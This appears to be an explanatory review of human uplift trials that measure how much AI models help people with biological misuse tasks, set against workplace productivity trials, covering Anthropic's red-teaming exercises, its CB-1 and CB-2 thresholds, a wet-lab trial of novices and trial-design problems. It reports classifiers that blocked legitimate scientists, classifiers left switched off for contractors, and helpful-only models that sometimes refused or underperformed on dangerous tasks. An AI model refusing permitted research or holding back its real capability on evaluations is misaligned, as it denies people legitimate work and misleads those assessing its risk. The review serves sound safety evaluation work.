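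The exercise cannot establish that conclusion because all six teams had the model, so there is no measure of how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. With three teams of each kind, the generalists could also have scored higher by chance. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists scored slightly higher. But the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, which suggests that any remaining advantage was modest.

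Graders of the June exercise also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, averaging 72.5. The teams had the equivalent of two working days, so the average estimate implies a speedup of about 36 times. However, nobody did the work without AI for comparison, and estimates of time saved were badly wrong in METR's first trial.

Anthropic tested its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on new tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two planning exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.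 No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The quoted results do not mention a group working without AI.

These exercises test more than the protocol trial did, because teams have to come up with an approach as well as write down a known one. They are closer to the work of developing a new weapon, which had become Anthropic's main concern. But they can't show how much better people do with Claude than without it, which the trials of 2025 and April 2026 were designed to measure.

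### Experts as the measuring instrument

Anthropic said in September that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is reasonable for a small upgrade such as Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the protocol trial in June, when it reported significant gains over Mythos Preview. The more likely reason is that Anthropic already treated its best models as able to help with known weapons, so another protocol trial would not have changed the safeguards.

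As the trials became less prominent, expert red-teaming became more important. Specialists develop a scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means its insights are comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. More than a dozen experts tested Mythos Preview and gave it a median rating of 2. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

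Expert ratings can vary widely. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. With so few experts, replacing one could noticeably change the overall impression. Experts may also overrate a model outside their own field. Several who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with the subjects they knew least, but one warned that people may be worse at spotting its mistakes in those subjects.

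Testing may also have understated the models' abilities because it used helpful-only versions. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 occasionally refused or did worse on a small share of dangerous tasks. It also suspected that some of Mythos 5.1's scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Anthropic judged that neither problem changed its conclusions, but said the second modestly reduced its confidence.

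Anthropic also referred to findings from "uplift trials" in its September conclusion, but the only tests with people described in the results are red-teaming and the crop-disease exercise. It is therefore unclear which trials Anthropic meant or whether they included the new model.

### From test results to release decisions

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy for using these results. It now assesses models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause far greater harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

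The protocol trial was mainly relevant to CB-1 and had little influence on the safeguards. Mythos Preview missed the 1.8 level by a wide margin, but Anthropic still applied classifiers and access controls because it was hard to be confident either way. Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. A better result in the protocol trial would probably have changed neither decision.

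The scenario trial mattered more for CB-2. Every plan in it had critical shortcomings, which Anthropic cited as evidence that Mythos Preview was below that threshold. At the time, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups. Anthropic acknowledged that this wording, read literally, might already include many models that raise people's general productivity, and said it would probably revise it.

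By June, a model crossed the CB-2 threshold only if it could "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell just short, mainly because it rarely had original ideas and often failed to challenge a flawed plan, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success.

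The change of wording therefore affected the outcome. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August risk report said its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers while remaining below the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard for Anthropic to say both that its models may give such uplift and that they had not crossed the threshold. In Anthropic's defense, it said in April, before publishing the Mythos 5 results, that it would probably revise the wording, and a threshold that nearly every good model crosses would not help it choose between safeguards.

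Despite the below-CB-2 assessment, Anthropic gave Fable 5 additional classifiers that blocked advanced biological research requests and passed them to a weaker model. It cited the crop-disease exercise as the strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be near the threshold. That exercise had six teams and no control arm, yet it seems to have influenced the safeguards more than the controlled protocol trial did.

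The new classifiers also blocked legitimate scientists. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* nevertheless warns that the model could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The biological tests in the June card cannot establish this, because no group was restricted to other sources. Anthropic kept the expanded safeguards for Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November models, with strong biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application.

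Results from models without safeguards show a worst case only if the safeguards work in practice. The Next Web reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, a technical error left Anthropic's biology classifiers switched off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them screened them too poorly to keep out even a would-be attacker with basic skills. The models' training to refuse harmful requests was a separate protection. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company concluded that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely.

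### Criticism from outside

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably did not cross CB-2. But they objected that Anthropic's decision depended heavily on the subjective judgment of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. They were also concerned that Anthropic had published no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outside evaluators access to assess other risks. They called for more experts, new automated tests aimed at the hardest steps, and an outside body that could see the unpublished data and give its own verdict.

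In April, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgments because its models had reached the top of many of its more objective tests. It gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government bodies, for testing that covered biological risk, and Deloitte ran a separate expert panel on Mythos 5. But helping a company test its model is different from reviewing its conclusion with the freedom to publish a disagreement. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, now had the power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not used it.

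Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each of these system cards, agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but he doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal in advance when a model did. He asked what result would have counted as crossing it. In the protocol trial, an average below 1.8 critical failures would have counted. Anthropic published no such cutoff for the crop-disease exercises in June and September.

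## Does help on the screen carry over to the laboratory?

In 2025, AI's help on the screen carried over to the laboratory much less than experts had predicted. Across two studies that used nearly the same AI models, novices with AI were far better than novices with only the internet at answering difficult biology questions, but no more likely to complete a demanding series of laboratory tasks. The models' mistakes probably explain part of the gap, and newer models no longer make some of them. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of the 2026 models, or one with trained biologists, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

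### Novices at a computer

The strongest evidence that AI helps with on-screen biology tasks comes from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave questions from eight biology benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Participants had either the internet alone or the internet and several leading models, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

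AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, though by this estimate novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

The 57 participants formed two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most of them did a single long task in a randomly assigned condition. Alternating is a reasonable way to compare people with themselves, but the results for six of the eight benchmarks rest on ten people, however many questions they answered.

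Novices scored higher with AI than without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On a virology test, their average rose from 5% to 28%, while experts without AI averaged 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The exception was a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that giving people the paper spared them the hardest part, finding it. If so, some of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from faster searching, and someone with a library and enough time might have closed part of the gap. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so it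 is a weak basis for a general conclusion.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI averaged 25%. Merali found the same pattern among consultants, and Anthropic saw something similar among biologists. People also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When participants said they were completely certain, their scores averaged about 45% with AI and about 35% without it.

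On safeguards, the paper's abstract states that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dangerous information from the models. But that figure counts participants whose written responses gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest randomized trial so far of novices in a working biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and accepted nobody with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The control arm could read and watch almost anything online, but could not use AI, send emails or post questions on forums. The AI arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,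 without safety classifiers.

The five tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though all the materials were low-risk. Three of them made up the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

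The people who graded the results did not know who had used AI. Two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples before handing them over. Blinding was especially useful because some of the rules changed. For example, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, because the supplied quantities made the original mark unrealistic. They still did not know which participants had used AI, so they could not have picked a mark to favor either arm.

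Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
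| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The risk ratio is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have been a serious handicap or a considerable help. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

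The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favor would arise about 6% of the time (p = 0.059). This figure comes from a one-sided test for improvement, and the more common two-sided test would have given weaker evidence. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy because it excludes dropouts, and those who gave up with AI may differ from those who gave up without it.

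A gain on one task can easily go unnoticed in the result for the whole sequence. If AI had raised success at growing cells by the observed amount and changed nothing else, the share completing all three core tasks would have risen from 6.6% to about 8%, which is one extra person in a group of 77.

People also had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so an arm with more successful cell growers had more people attempting virus production. That alone would account for about half of the AI arm's lead at that step. AI may therefore have helped less with producing the virus than it appears from the table.

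After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Taken at face value, it suggests that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a threefold benefit is unlikely.

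### Progress without completion

A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish someone who never started a task from someone who failed at the last moment. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI arm was ahead on 21 steps and behind only on the last step of assembling DNA. In Active Site's summary, the AI arm is ahead on 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.

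The 22 steps are not separate tests, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems. The same people appear in all of them, and nobody reaches a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. Marcus overlooked a similar problem when he compared five results from the same group of experts to five coin tosses. Hong and colleagues avoided the problem by also comparing how far each person got. For each of the four tasks, they estimated a probability between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

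Some of the AI arm's lead came from getting started, since more of its participants began the tasks and they requested their first materials sooner. But they were no more likely to request the right materials.

Partial progress could still matter for misuse, because a novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, and a real attacker would have no fixed deadline. The trial cannot show whether that would happen, because the people who were ahead when it ended might have made no further progress.

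### What forecasters and participants expected

Most experts expected AI to make a clear difference. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before seeing it. The group included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

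| Who completes all three core tasks? | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do in either arm. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Their ranking below the other groups is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

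The result changed forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and nearly half left their forecast unchanged. A small change is reasonable after a trial with so few successes, and it also reflects how many other things would have to happen before a novice's laboratory skills led to an outbreak.

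Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably not just growing tired of the work. METR's programmers never noticed that AI had slowed them down. People may correct such mistaken beliefs faster in a laboratory, because failures such as dead cells are hard to overlook.

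Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day and turned to AI more often than to any single website. Yet participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a flask or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

### Why did so little of the help arrive?

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares these two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The age of the models cannot explain the difference, since novices in both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. If anything, the novices in the laboratory had more training in biology, as half were studying a biological subject.

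The traditional explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. The low success rates in both arms fit this view, but the results for growing cells do not. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control arm managed it without a teacher or AI. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The three SecureBio scientists, who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, warn against treating inexperience as a security measure.

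A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND gives good reason to think that the models' shortcomings also contributed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them. They did this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model.

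According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI arm made their final attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so the higher count made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

| People in the AI arm, DNA task | Number |
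|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, only 17 are known to have failed at the bench with a sound plan. Among all those with a sound plan, 41% succeeded. The other 48 might have done worse than that even with the right plan, because people who spot a model's mistakes are probably more careful in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the 48 would have failed anyway.

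This finding complicates the contrast between screen and bench, because much of the failure on the DNA task happened on the screen, where the models often gave wrong advice and novices could not tell. The finding is also consistent with the Scale AI study, in which novices with AI gave many more correct answers than the control group but were still usually wrong. Each correct answer raises a benchmark score, but one wrong choice at the start of a laboratory procedure can ruin all the later steps.

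Wrong advice does not fully explain why the two arms did equally well, though. The control arm had no AI advice, and 18% of its members succeeded at the DNA task, about the same share as in the AI arm. They must have made plenty of planning errors of their own. The reanalysis can establish at most that better advice would have given more people in the AI arm a chance to succeed.

Weak prompting probably played a part too. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI before the trial, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than newer models do. However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, though this is weak evidence either way because people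 may ask for more help when things are going badly. Weak prompting also can't explain the gap by itself, since novices in the Scale AI study improved greatly even though they got less out of the models than the models could produce alone.

Participants had at most 156 hours for five unfamiliar tasks, and the last task opened only in the 23rd session. More time would probably have raised success rates in both arms. The AI arm's lead on the intermediate steps is weak evidence that it would have gained more than the other arm.

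On balance, wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for the DNA task, because Rodriguez and colleagues traced it person by person. Nobody has published a similar count for producing the virus, where hands-on difficulty is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues reached similar conclusions about how people use AI in their earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos. They let people who failed the three-day procedure try again. Before the retries, three people with AI and one without it had succeeded. Afterward, the AI group's lead had narrowed to four against three. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with AI and two without it had made the intended product.

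The researchers also offered help to anyone who was stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt. This was sensible in a pilot, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret.

The researchers' observations were more informative than the scores. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the video and voice distracting and mostly went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the equipment problem, but its answers were so long that volunteers lost time reading them.

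Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They recommend splitting a procedure into segments that each person can attempt even after failing the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each. They think regulators and developers need to know how AI changes what people do more than they need a single yes-or-no answer.

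They are right that detail is valuable. Active Site's main result revealed little about why people failed, and SecureBio and RAND could find out only because the trial's notebooks and chat logs had been kept. Separate segments would also have avoided the problem that people could attempt the virus task only after growing cells.

But the argument against hypothesis tests does not follow, because differences between people are the reason to randomize and to recruit more participants. Without a comparison group, someone watching a novice follow bad advice from a chatbot cannot know whether the same novice would have found equally bad advice online. Some decisions also require a yes or no, such as whether a company should release a model without extra safeguards. In one trial, Hong and colleagues tested a main outcome they had registered in advance and also kept a detailed record of each step.

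The pilot also exposed a problem with choosing the task. If most people can do it without AI, as happened in Anthropic's small laboratory study of 2024, there is no room for AI to help. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore prefer a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. Active Site's trial came close to that, but its task was so hard that almost nobody in the AI arm could finish either.

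### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some biosecurity writers object that trials with novices measure the wrong danger. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that students can complete such work with AI, people with more training may have long had that help. Two past cases lend this objection some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with advanced science degrees, and the likely culprit in the American anthrax attacks of 2001 was a biodefense researcher.

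The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, with or without a doctorate in biology, a country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people. If 200,000 people in that country had the doctorate, most likely none of them would be among the 300. The experts would need to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as novices to pose the same overall risk.

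The ratio of 1,500 may not be prohibitive, because if an untrained person working alone has almost no chance of success, an expert could easily be thousands of times as likely to succeed. The two positions therefore depend on how close to zero a novice's chances are, which trials like Active Site's can help to measure. Both positions also leave out people in between, such as a biology graduate who lacks one particular skill. A model that supplies that skill could greatly improve such a person's chances without the effect appearing in a trial with beginners.

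Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI gave more help to participants with more biology experience, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. They suggest that expertise may explain why trained researchers report better results with AI than the novices in the trial achieved.

Testing experts at the bench would be harder. A recent graduate and a professor with 20 years of practice may both count as experts, so in a small trial chance could easily put the stronger ones in one arm. A crossover design would reduce this problem, but it would need two tasks that are equally difficult and different enough that learning from the first gives little help with the second. In a post for METR, one of the Active Site trial's senior researchers calls for piloting such studies now and warns that success is also harder to define when the work is new.

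### What has changed since 2025

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the Active Site trial. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, at least for the DNA task. But this prediction is based on the models' answers to questions, and a novice may still misread a correct answer.

Tests of the models alone suggest that practical judgment remains a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point, asked which experiment to do next, and graded the answers against what the scientists had decided. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had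 the relevant knowledge. The scientists may not always have made the best choice, so a perfect score is not necessarily the right target.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark built around routine laboratory data. OpenAI points out that older tests often use clean images selected for publication, while everyday work involves failed experiments and conflicting observations. This is another reason a high score on an older benchmark may be a poor guide to how well a novice would do in the laboratory.

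Working scientists seem to have noticed a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. This evidence is about trained people doing legitimate research, but it does not come from a controlled comparison.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, less than the estimated $2.9 million spent on one well-known biology benchmark, so repeating it would not be prohibitively expensive. Staffing was the bigger constraint, since four people worked on the trial for more than a year. Companies released four leading models during the trial, so METR proposes running one about every six months to check whether the faster tests still predict what people can do.

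Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. The forecasters answered before SecureBio and RAND showed how many people had failed with a plan that could never have worked.

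## Do the two kinds of trial share designs and blind spots?

Productivity trials and misuse trials have the same basic design and most of the same weaknesses, which on balance probably make AI look less useful than it is. Underestimating AI makes a company more cautious about buying a tool, but it could lead a developer to judge a dangerous model safe to release.

The table compares five productivity trials with six misuse trials. It includes METR's second trial because so many of the shared problems appeared in it, although METR (2026) considers that trial's estimate unreliable.

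| Trial | Participants | Unit assigned to an arm | Control arm | Task | Outcome | Model and safeguards | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | 16 experienced open-source developers | Task (246) | Internet without generative AI | Their own projects | Time | Any public tool, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 |
| METR's second trial | 57 open-source developers | Task (over 800) | No AI | Their own projects | Time | Any public tool, including agents | From August 2025 |
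| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Person | No AI | Product launch or brand case | Quality, correctness, time | GPT-4 of April 2023 | About 30 to 90 minutes |
| Procter & Gamble trial | 791 employees | Person or pair | No AI | Real problems from their business units | Expert scores | Tool based on GPT-4 | One day |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 288 researchers in 103 teams | Team | No AI | Checking a published paper | Results reproduced, errors found | ChatGPT, mainly GPT-4 or GPT-4o | Seven hours |
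| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Team | Internet only | Plan for a biological attack | Expert scores | Two public chatbots, safeguards on | Seven weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | 50 biology PhDs, 50 students | Person | Internet only | Written answers to five research tasks | Expert scores | GPT-4, safeguards on for students only | Up to five hours |
| Anthropic's planning trial | Groups of 8 to 10 contractors | Person | Basic internet only | Plan for acquiring a weapon | Rubric score | Claude 4 models, safeguards off | Up to two days |
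| Anthropic's protocol trial | 28 PhD-level biologists | Person | Internet only | Written laboratory protocol | Critical failures | Two Claude models, safeguards off | 16 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Question or person | Internet only | Biology questions and computer tasks | Accuracy | Several leading models, safeguards on | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Person | Internet only | Five laboratory tasks | Success at each task | Leading models, safety classifiers off | Eight weeks |

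The trials usually assigned AI access at random, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so for ten of their novices, and Anthropic may not have done so in its protocol trial.

### Nine problems that practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labor. The interviews covered 16 trials, with a median of 110 participants. Six of the trials concerned biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse. Interviewees did not expect to publish three of the trials, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies test their own models.

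Paskov and colleagues sorted the answers into nine problems and judged how far each one is peculiar to language models.

| Problem | What goes wrong | New with language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete pathways | The task covers only some of the ways to reach a goal | No, but more severe |
| Choice of control | It is unclear what working without AI should mean | Partly |
| Recruitment | The people who matter are unavailable or too expensive | No, but more severe |
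| Skill with AI | Users differ in skill, and they improve over time | Partly |
| Changing models | The system changes while the trial is running | Yes |
| Leaks between arms | The control arm uses AI or learns from people who do | Partly |
| Expectations | Participants know whether they have AI | Partly |
| Documentation | Secrecy keeps methods out of print | No, but more severe |
| Interpretation | Readers apply a result to later models and users | No, but more severe |

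"Partly" means that researchers in other fields know the problem but their usual remedies fall short. The study does not rank the problems by kind of trial. Judging by the published trials, five of the problems are worse in misuse trials: incomplete pathways, recruitment, skill with AI, documentation and interpretation.

### Workers and stand-ins

A productivity trial can usually recruit the people whose work it studies, so its main bias comes from those who decline to take part. If the developers who benefit most from AI refuse to work without it, as happened in METR's second trial, the estimate of AI's benefit is too low. Cost can still force researchers to recruit substitutes. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI in legal work with law students because practicing lawyers charge too much for their time.

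Misuse trials always need substitutes, such as paid volunteers, because nobody can recruit attackers. This could make the trials either underestimate or overestimate AI's help, since a determined attacker would work harder than a volunteer both with a chatbot and when searching the internet without one. Trials can also overestimate how much AI helps a typical beginner if participants have experience with language models. Some of the biology novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had already worked on evaluating models or writing prompts for them, and may have got more out of the models than other beginners would.

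The choice of substitute can also determine the result. Every plan in Anthropic's scenario trial of Mythos Preview had critical shortcomings, but experts consistently came up with largely feasible scenarios. The trial looks more reassuring on its own than it does alongside the experts' scenarios.

An average can hide the people of most concern even if the volunteers are well chosen. If AI makes no difference to 95 of 100 volunteers but lets the other five finish a task they could not have done without it, the average gain is five percentage points. An employer might reasonably ignore a gain that small, but in a misuse trial those five people would be the main finding.

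### What the control arm has, and what leaks into it

The control arm's tools determine what the trial measures. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before GitHub Copilot, so even a trial of Copilot compares a newer aid with an older one. As companies build AI into search engines and office software, a control arm without any AI becomes less like ordinary life. A trial with such a control arm can still measure how much difference AI makes compared with working without it, but it exaggerates what a new model adds for someone who already has an older one.

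Comparing each model only with its predecessor creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a large cumulative gain. An interviewee likened this to boiling a frog. If each of five successive models made people 20% more productive than the one before, each comparison would show only a modest gain, but together the five would make people about 2.5 times as productive. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a fixed reference point, the tools of 2023.

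Keeping AI out of the control arm is harder than keeping a drug from patients in a medical trial, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to avoid Google's AI summaries by searching in its "Web" tab. The researchers recorded every use of the models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Hong and colleagues supplied the laptops, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, put the two arms in separate rooms and banned homework. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted in an exit survey that they had sometimes used AI. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without reporting it.

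When people in the control arm secretly use AI, the trial underestimates AI's effect. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 25% to 50%, and a fifth of the control arm uses it with the same benefit. The control arm's success rate rises to 30%, so the measured gain falls from 25 percentage points to 20.

AI can also affect results in the no-AI arm without anyone breaking the rules. People in the same class or office share tips they got from a chatbot. In METR's design, each developer works in both arms, so a developer who learns something about the code from an AI tool on one task may need less time for the next task, even if AI is off limits for it. Assigning whole teams to one arm, as RAND and the AI Replication Games did, prevents teammates from passing tips between arms but leaves far fewer units to compare.

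Practitioners suggested remedies to Paskov and colleagues, including monitoring, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty after the trial in which people can admit to cheating without losing pay. Most of the people who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than an attacker would. A large bonus would bring their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it would also tempt the control arm to use AI.

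### One task among many

Misuse trials have to narrow the task drastically, because there may be many ways to cause a given harm and researchers can test only one or two. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others. In an invented example, three routes to a goal each have a 1% chance of success, and AI raises the chance to 10% on the third route but does not change it on the first two. A trial of either of the first two would find no uplift, but an attacker who looked into the options would choose the third.

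Productivity trials have a version of the same problem, even when people do their own work. Developers in METR's second trial said that, with agents, they attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI. METR had them describe each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. A fair comparison requires this, but it prevents the trial from measuring the benefit of choosing tasks that suit AI. In both kinds of trial, fixing the task makes AI look less useful than it is, because people can't choose the tasks where it helps most.

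Researchers can also err in the other direction by choosing tasks the model is known to do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose the shoe tasks this way, but balanced them with a case that GPT-4 got wrong.

Leaving out steps has a less predictable effect. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, and had them do each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory and use the product of one task in the next. The success rates in both arms are therefore higher than an attacker working from scratch could expect. Whether the trial overstates or understates uplift depends on how much AI would have helped with the missing steps, which nobody has measured.

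### Time, quality and success

Time is a sensitive outcome because every finished task adds information, but it is a fair measure only if the work is equally good with and without AI. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Measuring only time understates the benefit of AI if developers spend the time it saves on extra tests, and overstates it if they accept sloppier code from an agent.

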